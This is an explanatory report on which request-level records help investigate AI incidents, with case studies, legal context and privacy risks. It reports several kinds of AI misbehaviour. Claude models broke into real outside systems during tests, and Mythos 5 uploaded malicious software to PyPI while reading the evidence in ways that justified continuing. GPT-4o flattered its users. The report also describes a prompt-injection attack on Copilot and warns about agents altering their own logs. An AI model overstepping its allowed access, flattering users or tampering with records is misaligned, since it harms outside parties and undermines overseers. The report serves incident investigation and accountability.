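| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, errors | Contextual factors |

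Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information. The pharmacy's record covers parts of three: the time and identifier, the version and settings, and the filter results. They want the exact model and system version in every incident report, because investigators need it to group incidents with the same source and to recreate them. Prompts and reasoning may contain personal data, so under their proposal companies would keep the complete logs, put redacted versions in reports and share the rest with investigators on request.

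Ezell and colleagues give an example of what outsiders can learn about an incident without the system's logs. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could infer from public information that Copilot's safeguards had missed the instructions. They could not determine whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, because the model version alone would not be enough.

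Investigating an attack on an agent requires more information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on such an attack should contain. The list includes the agent's whole trajectory, including what it read from and wrote to memory, who delegated each task, and its messages with other agents. Reports should also compare what the design allowed with what happened. For example, if an agent writes code that makes private data public, the investigation should examine the human review if a person approved the code before its release, or the agent's permissions if the agent released it on its own.

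### Anthropic's misrouted requests

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run its models. The first appeared on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

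Anthropic began investigating only in late August. The early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the company's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

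A model field would have been accurate but unhelpful, because Sonnet 4 did answer these requests. A label showing which group of servers handled each request could have helped much more. Suppose an answer from the wrong servers was ten times as likely to cause a complaint. Those servers would have accounted for about 7% of complaints when they handled 0.8% of requests, and about two-thirds when they handled 16%. Engineers could have noticed either imbalance without reading any conversations, as long as each complaint came with a request identifier.

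Anthropic could later calculate how many requests had gone to the wrong servers, so it evidently had some routing data. But it said it lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. A server label in the response would have let customers look for a pattern themselves. Schmalbach's route receipt would not contain one, because the proposal excludes details of a provider's infrastructure. An arbitrary label such as "group 7" might be an acceptable compromise, since customers could report it without learning what it meant.

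The two other bugs affected how the software chose tokens. One was the fault that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. This bug sometimes excluded the most likely next token. Its appearance varied with unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

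A record of the chip type and software version would have shown engineers which machines were affected, but they would still have had to reproduce the compiler bug to understand it. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and reversed the change there as a precaution.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday the company could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

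Within a few days, the name "GPT-4o" referred to the updated model with its original prompt, the same model with a revised prompt, and the older model. A snapshot field would have identified the older model, but distinguishing the two prompts would also have required a prompt version. These fields would have helped users most, because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance. With both fields, a researcher could have sorted a collection of odd replies from that weekend by configuration.

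OpenAI already knew it had changed the model, so the fields would have saved it little time. It needed to learn which part of the training was responsible and why its tests had missed the problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

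Pre-release tests had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. No record of an individual request could have revealed these decisions. Schmalbach agrees that this incident "was not a route-receipt failure" and uses it only to show how much an update can change a model's behaviour.

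### The changed Grok prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Grok's developer, xAI, said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. According to Neowin, whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process, and the company did not disclose who it was.

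A hash of the system prompt would have been the most useful field for this incident. Replies from before and after 3:15 would have had different hashes, so outsiders could have worked out when the prompt changed without seeing its text. If the prompt included the current date, the software would have to hash only the fixed part, or the hash would change every day. The model version would not have helped if xAI ran the same model throughout.

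A hash would not have revealed the new instruction or who wrote it. Investigators would have needed the prompt itself and a log of who made and approved each change.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It also set up a round-the-clock team to watch for incidents that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publishing the prompts would be more informative if each reply also carried a hash, because readers could then check whether the published prompt matched the one in use. Engadget adds that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

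### A disputed drop in Claude's reasoning

The best case for recording computation comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In early 2026, users complained that it had become careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.
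- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. In later tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop because of this line.

Anthropic took over a week to find the cause of the second problem. Its employees had been using different versions of the tool than the public (InfoQ, 2026), and the bug appeared only in sessions that users had left and later resumed.

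Meanwhile, a customer had investigated from the outside. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a GitHub report by benvanik (2026), examined 6,852 session files stored on the user's own computer. InfoQ credits the analysis to Stella Laurenzo. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit in early February but only 2.0 by mid-March, which is good evidence that its behaviour had changed on these projects.

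The cause was harder to establish because the newer files no longer contained Claude's reasoning. The report estimated the length of the missing reasoning from the length of its attached digital signature, and concluded that it had fallen by about 67% by late February. It also linked the decline in quality to a setting that hid the reasoning. An Anthropic engineer posting as bcherny replied that this setting changed only what users saw. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a switch on 9 February that let Claude decide how long to think.

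The user had also started running many more sessions at once, which makes the before-and-after comparison less reliable. Recording each request's effort setting and reasoning token count would have resolved part of the dispute, because it could show whether reasoning was hidden or reduced. The report included a request for Anthropic to provide such a token count, and the company's API documentation now includes one.

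Token counts might have exposed the deletion bug too. Each time the tool deleted reasoning, it also failed to reuse saved computation from earlier in the conversation, so a sudden fall in the number of reused input tokens would have been a useful clue.

### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes more serious incidents. They occurred during tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In three incidents, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations.

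Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and identified these incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. But the search, which used an AI agent, had missed some transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

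A metadata field for network access could have shortened the search, but only if software measured the connection. Anthropic and the company that built the tests both thought the tests were offline, so a value copied from the planned settings would have been wrong in every affected run. A count of connections to outside addresses could have revealed the mistake in January, six months before Anthropic discovered it. Investigators would also need to know whether the access was intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet.

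Explaining Claude's behavior required full transcripts. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. By September, the company thought it had relied too heavily on those statements.

The main evidence came from experiments on the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public collection of Python programs. Researchers showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

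The researchers also edited the transcript and restarted the model from chosen points. Stronger hints that the internet was real did not significantly change its behaviour. When a message stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by its original route, though in 22% of trials it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, but could not find a single root cause in the model's training.

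Metadata could have led the researchers to the right transcript sooner, but they needed the transcript's contents and the model itself for these experiments.

### Which fields would have helped

The table separates fields that could have narrowed each search from those that would have made little difference.

| Case | Field helpful | Field irrelevant | What investigators still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
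| Misrouted requests, 2025 | Server group | Model name | Complaints linked to request identifiers |
| Token-selection bugs, 2025 | Chip type and software version | Effort setting | Tests that reproduced the faults |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | Snapshot and prompt version | Safety-filter status | Training and testing records |
| Grok's changed prompt, 2025 | Hash of the system prompt | Model version | Prompt text and change log |
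| Claude Code's decline, 2026 | Effort setting and token counts | Safety-filter status | Session history and prompt changes |
| Break-ins during tests, 2026 | Measured network access | Effort setting | Full transcripts and access to the models |

A basic record of provenance, model version, compute and filter status would contain the main facts in only two of the six cases, GPT-4o and Claude Code. The main facts in the other four concern the surrounding system, including its servers, software, prompt and network connection. This is a reason to add a few fields, especially a prompt hash, which takes little computation and could have helped in three of the six cases.

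These judgements benefit from hindsight. An engineer in August 2025 would not have known that the server group mattered more than dozens of other possible fields. The cases are also unusual, because companies tend to explain failures that many people have noticed. An ordinary complaint from one customer might more often be caused by a changed alias or a filter, but these cases don't show how often that happens.

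Schmalbach, Ezell et al. and Pustozerova et al. did not measure whether metadata makes investigations faster or more accurate. A controlled study could give two groups of engineers the same faulty answers, provide only one group with the metadata, and compare how long each group took and how often it found the right cause. As a simpler first step, Schmalbach suggests collecting public incidents and assessing whether a receipt would have made each one easier to detect, explain or reproduce.

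### Investigating the pharmacy's wrong dose

The pharmacy's case shows how an engineer could use the record and the transcript together. The details that follow are invented. On Wednesday, the customer sends in a screenshot with the identifier req-7f3a91, and an engineer uses it to find the matching records at the pharmacy and the provider.

The records rule out several explanations. The provider had moved the request from priority to standard service, but it had not switched to a fallback model. Both filters had checked the request and taken no action. The answer was complete, so a length limit had not cut off a correction.

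The model snapshot is the difference that stands out. It dates from 20 November, but the pharmacy last tested its assistant in October. The engineer could blame the new model and investigate no further.

The engineer opens the app's own log and finds that the app retrieved a passage from the leaflet for a tablet of half the strength, which people take four times a day. The engineer now has two possible causes, the snapshot and the leaflet, and reruns the question 20 times with each combination of the two.

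| Snapshot | Wrong answers with the wrong leaflet | Wrong answers with the right leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| October | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 20 November | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The retrieved leaflet was the main cause of the error, but the new snapshot made it much more common. The October model usually asked which strength the customer had, which hid the retrieval fault during testing, while the November model usually answered without asking. If the pharmacy had relied on the metadata and returned to the old snapshot, some customers would still have received the wrong dose. The pharmacy needs to fix the retrieval software and add this question to its tests.

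At the 0.43 cents per request calculated earlier, all 80 reruns would cost about 34 cents. Keeping the question, the prompt and the retrieved passage long enough to make the comparison would cost more.

### Why an answer can be hard to reproduce

The 20 correct answers with the right leaflet don't prove that the fault has gone, because the randomness in a model's word choices means that a mistake may appear in only some reruns. If the chance of a wrong answer is p, the chance that n reruns are all correct is:

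(1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% error rate, 20 reruns would all be correct about 36% of the time. The engineer would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A single correct rerun is therefore very weak evidence that the customer was mistaken.

Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the random seed and settings such as temperature, which can make a rerun much closer to the original. Small rounding differences between chips can still change the answer. Schmalbach adds that search results, document indexes and stored computations may have changed since the original run. Engineers should therefore save the retrieved passage itself.

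Providers also retire old models. If the October snapshot is no longer available, the pharmacy can't make the comparison in the table, even though its records name the right version. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes that would let investigators of severe incidents use the same model version in the same technical environment. The provider would have to preserve the weights and the software that ran them, which is a bigger commitment than recording a version number.

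The text of the request may be deleted sooner. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some business customers, Anthropic stored nothing by default. An investigator with a valid identifier may therefore find a record but no transcript.

A complaint may also arrive without an identifier because the customer cropped it out of a screenshot or copied only the sentence about the dose. If the pharmacy's assistant handles 200 questions an hour and the customer remembers only that it was Tuesday afternoon, the engineer might have to search 800 conversations, several of which could contain the same answer.

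### Harm spread over many requests

An AI agent may call a model hundreds of times to complete one task. In the run where it published malicious software on PyPI, Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It settled on its plan within the first 70 and published the software after about 1,400. Opening an email account and uploading a program are ordinary activities, so the record of each request could have looked unremarkable.

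To reconstruct a run like this, investigators need an identifier that links all its requests, the order of those requests, and the purpose of each step. Timestamps alone may not establish the order because clocks on different machines can disagree, as Pustozerova and colleagues note. If one agent gives work to another, investigators also need a record of who started the task and whose permissions each agent was using.

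The order of messages can affect an agent's behaviour as well as the investigator's understanding of it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. An investigator could not see this difference from a list of instructions unless it showed where each one appeared.

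An attacker could add misleading information to an agent's memory a little at a time, and the agent might act on it months later. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk AI systems could expire before anyone recognises such an attack. They also warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs, so a company should store them where the agent can't change them. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence.

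### Recorders in cars and robots

Per-request metadata can narrow the possible causes of an incident without fully explaining it, much like the event data recorders in many cars. These recorders store facts such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. US rules specify a common set of fields for them, whereas AI providers still choose their own. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. Speed and braking data would describe how the car moved in both cases, but an investigator would need the camera images to discover that it had misidentified the sign.

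In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. It would continuously record what a robot's sensors detected and its relevant internal state, so that investigators could work out why the robot acted as it did. Such a record is closer to an AI agent's full activity log than to a short metadata record.

A car's recorder needs to keep only the last few seconds of data because the crash itself triggers it to save them. When a pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong dose, nothing signals the error at the time. The pharmacy may learn of it only when a customer complains weeks later, so it has to decide in advance how much of every conversation to keep.

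## Does disclosure make providers more accountable?

The pharmacy's engineer worked out why the assistant gave the wrong dose, but knowing the cause doesn't oblige anyone to fix the fault or compensate the customer. A record makes a provider accountable only if someone outside the company receives it, understands it, can demand an explanation, and can impose a consequence if the explanation is poor. Otherwise, the provider can disclose a great deal without having to change anything.

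Four groups could use the pharmacy's record, and each has different powers.

| Who | What they usually receive | What they can demand | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The answer, perhaps with an AI notice | A reply to a complaint | Stop using the assistant, or sue |
| Pharmacy | The provider's response fields | Whatever its contract allows | Change provider, or claim under the contract |
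| Regulator | Incident reports | Documents and logs, within its legal powers | Fine the company |
| Court | Evidence from both sides | Documents and testimony | Award damages or order changes |

Different readers need different versions of the record. An input count of 1,840 tokens is useful to a pharmacy's engineer but not to a customer who has taken too many tablets. NTIA warns that technical documents in each company's own style burden consumers much as dense privacy notices do, and it recommends disclosing information at several levels of detail.

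### How readers respond to AI labels

Much of the evidence on how the public responds to disclosure comes from experiments with labels that identify content as AI-generated. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested such labels on a nationally representative sample of UK adults. People rated information as less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had limited effects beyond that. The result did not differ significantly between one-sided texts and texts that presented both sides.

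Labels also reduce trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, summarises 13 earlier experiments with more than 3,000 participants in total. Disclosing the use of AI lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected it. The paper also describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated". A similar label on the pharmacy's answers could make customers doubt the correct doses as much as the wrong ones.

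*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that gave only the AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts. Warnings, with or without the origin, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. A content credential can support only a label about origin, because it contains no judgement about whether the content is misleading.

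Labels can also make unlabelled content more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that when only some items carry a credibility warning, people trust the others more, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a similar result for AI images. Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but participants became more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images.

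This matters because platforms miss much of the AI content they carry. Suppose 30 of the 100 posts in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of them, roughly the rate in Indicator's first test. Of the 90 unlabelled posts, 20 are still AI-generated, so a reader who takes a missing label as a sign of human work will be wrong about 22% of them. If the platform labelled 27 of the 30, the reader would be wrong about 4% of the 73 unlabelled posts.

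One experiment suggests that AI labels affect trust less in a chatbot. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans but labeled some as AI-written. The AI label reduced trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. The pharmacy's customers already know that every answer comes from an AI system, so another label might not change their trust much.

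Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's AI Transparency Act, describes its goal in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) as giving people "better information so they can decide for themselves who and what to trust". The experiments give some reason to doubt that labels help people do this, because readers treat a label about origin as evidence about accuracy. The experiments also tested only labels about whether AI was involved, so they provide little evidence about how people would use a model version or a safety filter's status.

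### Where the record gets lost

The customer can't react to metadata they never receive. The provider's response to req-7f3a91 included the snapshot and the token counts along with the answer, but the pharmacy's app needs only the answer to fill the chat window. Unless its developers wrote code to save the other fields, the app loses them when the request ends.

Many pharmacies would buy an assistant from a software company instead of building one. The software company would receive the provider's response and might pass only the text to the pharmacy. A reseller would add another handover. Each company can pass on only what it received, so the person with the most at stake, who is last in line, usually has the least information.

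A pharmacy with its own branded chatbot probably counts as the chatbot's provider under the EU's AI Act, so it may be responsible for a system whose most important records are on someone else's servers.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that a provider's watermark doesn't replace the deployer's own duty to label AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as public health. If the pharmacy published an AI-written article about vaccines, the article would need a visible label unless a person had properly reviewed it, not just checked its grammar, and someone took legal responsibility for publishing it. The firm advises companies to document these reviews, which would create a record of who was responsible. The duty doesn't automatically extend to one-to-one messages, such as the answer about the dose.

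Contracts could keep more of the record intact. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers' licences to preserve the system's ability to add its hidden disclosure, but the Act doesn't cover text. For its chat answers, the pharmacy would want a contract that requires the provider to return the exact snapshot and filter status, and to keep the matching log long enough for complaints to arrive. A single pharmacy has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, so it would probably depend on the provider's standard terms.

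### What regulators receive

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission wants these reports to reveal risks early and make companies accountable. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

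If the wrong dose put the customer in hospital, the harm could qualify, but the pharmacy's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system. The model's developer may have a separate duty under Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report "relevant information" about them without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

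California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers a narrower set of incidents. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. These include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk, but would not include one wrong dose.

| Rule | Who reports | Request-level records in the report |
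|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Not listed in the article |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Only if they are "relevant information" |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Not required; date, reasons and a short description are enough |

A regulator could receive a valid report without learning which model snapshot produced the harmful output. EU authorities will be able to request the logs of a high-risk system, but companies won't have to keep those logs until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, how much a regulator can learn about a request will depend partly on what the company chose to save.

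Regulators have had little time to enforce the marking rules, which have covered older systems in the EU only since 2 December. The maximum EU fine for large companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A pharmacy chain with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000, while an AI company with a turnover of €10 billion could face €300 million.

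Journalists and campaigners have produced some of the early evidence on compliance, such as Indicator and WITNESS's survey of public detectors. Findings like these can lead to an investigation, but only the authorities can impose a fine.

### What chat records contribute in court

Courts have the strongest powers in the chain, and several current lawsuits depend heavily on chat records. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (Edelson PC, 2025) alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him plan his death.

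They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The weekly count rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April, yet the system never ended a conversation. The last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk.

If these allegations are accurate, the filter missed the photograph, and OpenAI failed to act effectively on hundreds of earlier messages that the filter had detected. The first failure raises questions about the quality of the filter, and the second about what OpenAI knew and why it didn't act. To distinguish the two, a record would need to show what the company did after each flag as well as the filter's scores.

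Where the scores came from also matters, because OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, and anyone with the saved messages could run them through it later. Those later scores would show what the tool could detect, but not what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. A time-stamped filter status for each message could establish what those systems recorded.

The model version links a conversation to the company's decisions about that model. The Raine family's lawyers allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o to one week to launch it before a Google event. That allegation matters most if GPT-4o generated the answers Adam received. Lawyers for other families asked for their cases to be handled jointly, partly because all involved the same version of ChatGPT.

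OpenAI has used the same conversations in its defence. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Both sides can quote the record accurately and still disagree about the cause of his death.

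Families may struggle to get the record. Raine's lawyers write that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if his parents had not searched his devices. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in Lebanon in April 2026. Habib told reporters that the family had no information for three months while the authorities examined Mathias's devices (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

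Another group of cases mainly concerns how OpenAI responded to a flag. In February 2026, a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, left eight victims dead and 27 people injured. In seven lawsuits, families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). The flag, if it existed, would be evidence that OpenAI's systems had detected a danger, but the families would still have to prove that the company had a duty to report it and that a report could have prevented the attack.

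OpenAI tried to keep the shooter's conversations secret. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company had not shown compelling reasons to do so, and ordered their release on 8 December. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that tactical advice, instructions for making weapons and some identifying details will stay sealed. The public can compare the released conversations with both sides' accounts, which a flag alone would not allow.

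None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT caused a death. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined 12 cases, including Raine's. Focal News reported on 1 December that the group had grown to 33. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a separate lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. That decision doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

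Even a perfect record of every request would not settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, a central question in the California cases. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which would require them to prove a defect but not carelessness. OpenAI argues that it is a service, to which strict liability doesn't apply.

### The case for disclosure

Providers usually promise in general terms that a product is safe or that its filters work. A record of each request lets outsiders check those promises against specific events. If a provider promised that a self-harm filter checked every message, a single record marked "not run" would show that it had broken the promise.

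Recent lawsuits show that such promises can have legal consequences. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' examples include dangerous medical advice and safeguards that users could easily get around. Records of individual requests could help a court test these examples. They would not help test the allegation that OpenAI failed to devote a promised share of its computing power to safety research, because that requires company-wide accounts.

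Disclosure can also make providers more accountable without a court. Anthropic dropped its plan to secretly weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers after researchers learned of it from the system card and objected. Without the card, they might never have known about the plan. This is good evidence that publicity can change a provider's behaviour, at least when knowledgeable customers notice the problem and the company cares about their opinion.

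### The case against disclosure

A company can also publish records that nobody uses. NTIA cites legal scholar Evelyn Douek's discussion of social media companies' transparency reports as "transparency theater". NTIA considers disclosures less useful for accountability when each company chooses what to include. Meta, for instance, gave a detailed breakdown of the training data for its first LLaMA model but said only that Llama 2 used a new mix that excluded data from Meta's own products and services. NTIA warns that such differences make it hard to tell whether a company is hiding information or doesn't have it.

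Voluntary disclosure may also hurt honest companies. If an AI label lowers trust, a company that labels its content could lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. This is a reason to require the same disclosures from everyone, but the requirement helps only if someone checks compliance. Otherwise a company can fill in every field, accurately or not, and point to the completed form when customers complain.

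The other serious objection is that disclosure can shift blame to users. A provider can argue that people saw a warning and continued anyway, or that they chose the wrong settings. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case shows how a company can use a chat history to point to the user's circumstances. The argument may be fair in a particular case, and excluding the chat history could mislead a court. But the provider usually has a fuller record and knows better how to interpret it, so a customer with only a screenshot is at a disadvantage.

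In the pharmacy's case, the provider could blame the pharmacy for choosing the cheap "low" effort setting. The pharmacy could reply that its alias had started pointing to a new model. According to the reruns, neither is a full explanation, because the retrieval fault and the new snapshot both contributed. A court or regulator would need the transcript and the test results as well as the metadata to divide responsibility fairly.

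## What are the costs to privacy and security?

The pharmacy's engineer could investigate the wrong dose because the ID req-7f3a91 matched a single request. An employer, a government or a thief could use the same kind of ID to identify the person who made a request.

### How an identifier leads to a person

Suppose a nurse at a care home notices repeated mistakes with residents' medicines. She pastes her notes into the pharmacy's AI assistant, exports the summary as a PDF and sends it anonymously to a newspaper, which publishes the file. The care home wants to know who wrote it. The PDF doesn't contain her name, but its metadata contains a request identifier, req-52c8e0, and the time, 21:17:42.

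| Record | Who holds it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata in the PDF | Anyone with the file | Request req-52c8e0 |
| Provider's log | The provider | The request came from Example Pharmacy |
| Pharmacy's log | The pharmacy | The request came from customer account 48213 |
| Customer database | The pharmacy | The nurse's name, address and email |

The file alone doesn't identify her. But the care home could ask a court to make the pharmacy open its logs, a pharmacy employee could look her up as a favour, or a hacker could steal the logs and publish them.

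Removing the identifier might not protect her, because an exact time can also single out her request. If the assistant handles 200 questions an hour, there is about a 95% chance that no other request arrived in the same second as hers. If the metadata gave only the date, and the assistant ran for 12 hours a day, her request would be one of 2,400. Other facts could still narrow the search. If 1% of those requests ended in a PDF, 24 would remain, and if one customer in 20 lived in the care home's town, only about one of the 24 would be left.

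Device details create a similar risk. Wondrasek (2026), in *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials*, reports that the software developer Tim Bray found 29 items of camera data in a signed Leica photograph, including the camera's serial number. A warranty record might connect that number to the photographer's name. The number also links all the pictures from that camera, so someone who identifies the photographer of one has a strong clue to who took the rest.

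### The filmmaker in WITNESS's report

In July 2026, the human rights organisation WITNESS launched *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which uses seven scenarios to examine how provenance systems could expose people. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes one about a documentary filmmaker.

Her distributors require editing software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches these details to every file she exports. She could turn this off, but only in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened.

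Near the end of production, and without using any AI, she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but she doesn't know that she needs to check its credential, so her name is sent with the file.

WITNESS also describes how a government could identify someone from many files. The government could collect the credentials of an activist photographer's published work and map months of movements from the times, places and device identifiers they contain. Masnick quotes the report's warning that no single file would need to be sensitive.

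Checking a file can also expose the person who checks it, because the tool's operator may learn, for example, who is interested in a leaked video. Mistral, a French AI company, says it doesn't keep files submitted for verification (Williams, 2026, *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata*). But a record of the user's internet address and the time of the check could be sensitive even without the file.

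WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules, but it worries that a government could require journalists to register their identity before publishing with a verified credential. This would need no change to the C2PA standard. WITNESS thinks the more likely problem in the near term is that a well-meaning regulator will make credentials compulsory without understanding what they can reveal. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, told Fortune (2025) that people who see C2PA as a labelling system may not realise how many "layers of identifiable information" it can contain.

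### Whether people can sign anonymously

C2PA replies in *Due Diligence Actions* that its system is optional and requires no sensitive information. Since version 2.0, the assertions that C2PA controls can't include explicit personal information. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Proving Identity in Provenance* explains that the Creator Assertions Working Group covers names in a separate standard that builds on C2PA's.

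Keeping identity separate is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped the filmmaker, whose software added her identity by default. Software makers would need to leave identity out unless the user chooses to add it, and limit timestamps and serial numbers, which can identify people even though they aren't explicit personal information.

A publisher can remove some of these details before release. C2PA's guidance describes keeping a detailed manifest for internal use and publishing a redacted one.

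The signature can also identify someone. The risk is small for images from an AI company's servers, because the company signs them with its own key, but larger for cameras and phones, where a certificate may belong to one device. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares four ways to protect the signer's privacy.

| Method | Can readers link two files? | Can the certificate's issuer trace the signer? | Does it work with the current standard? |
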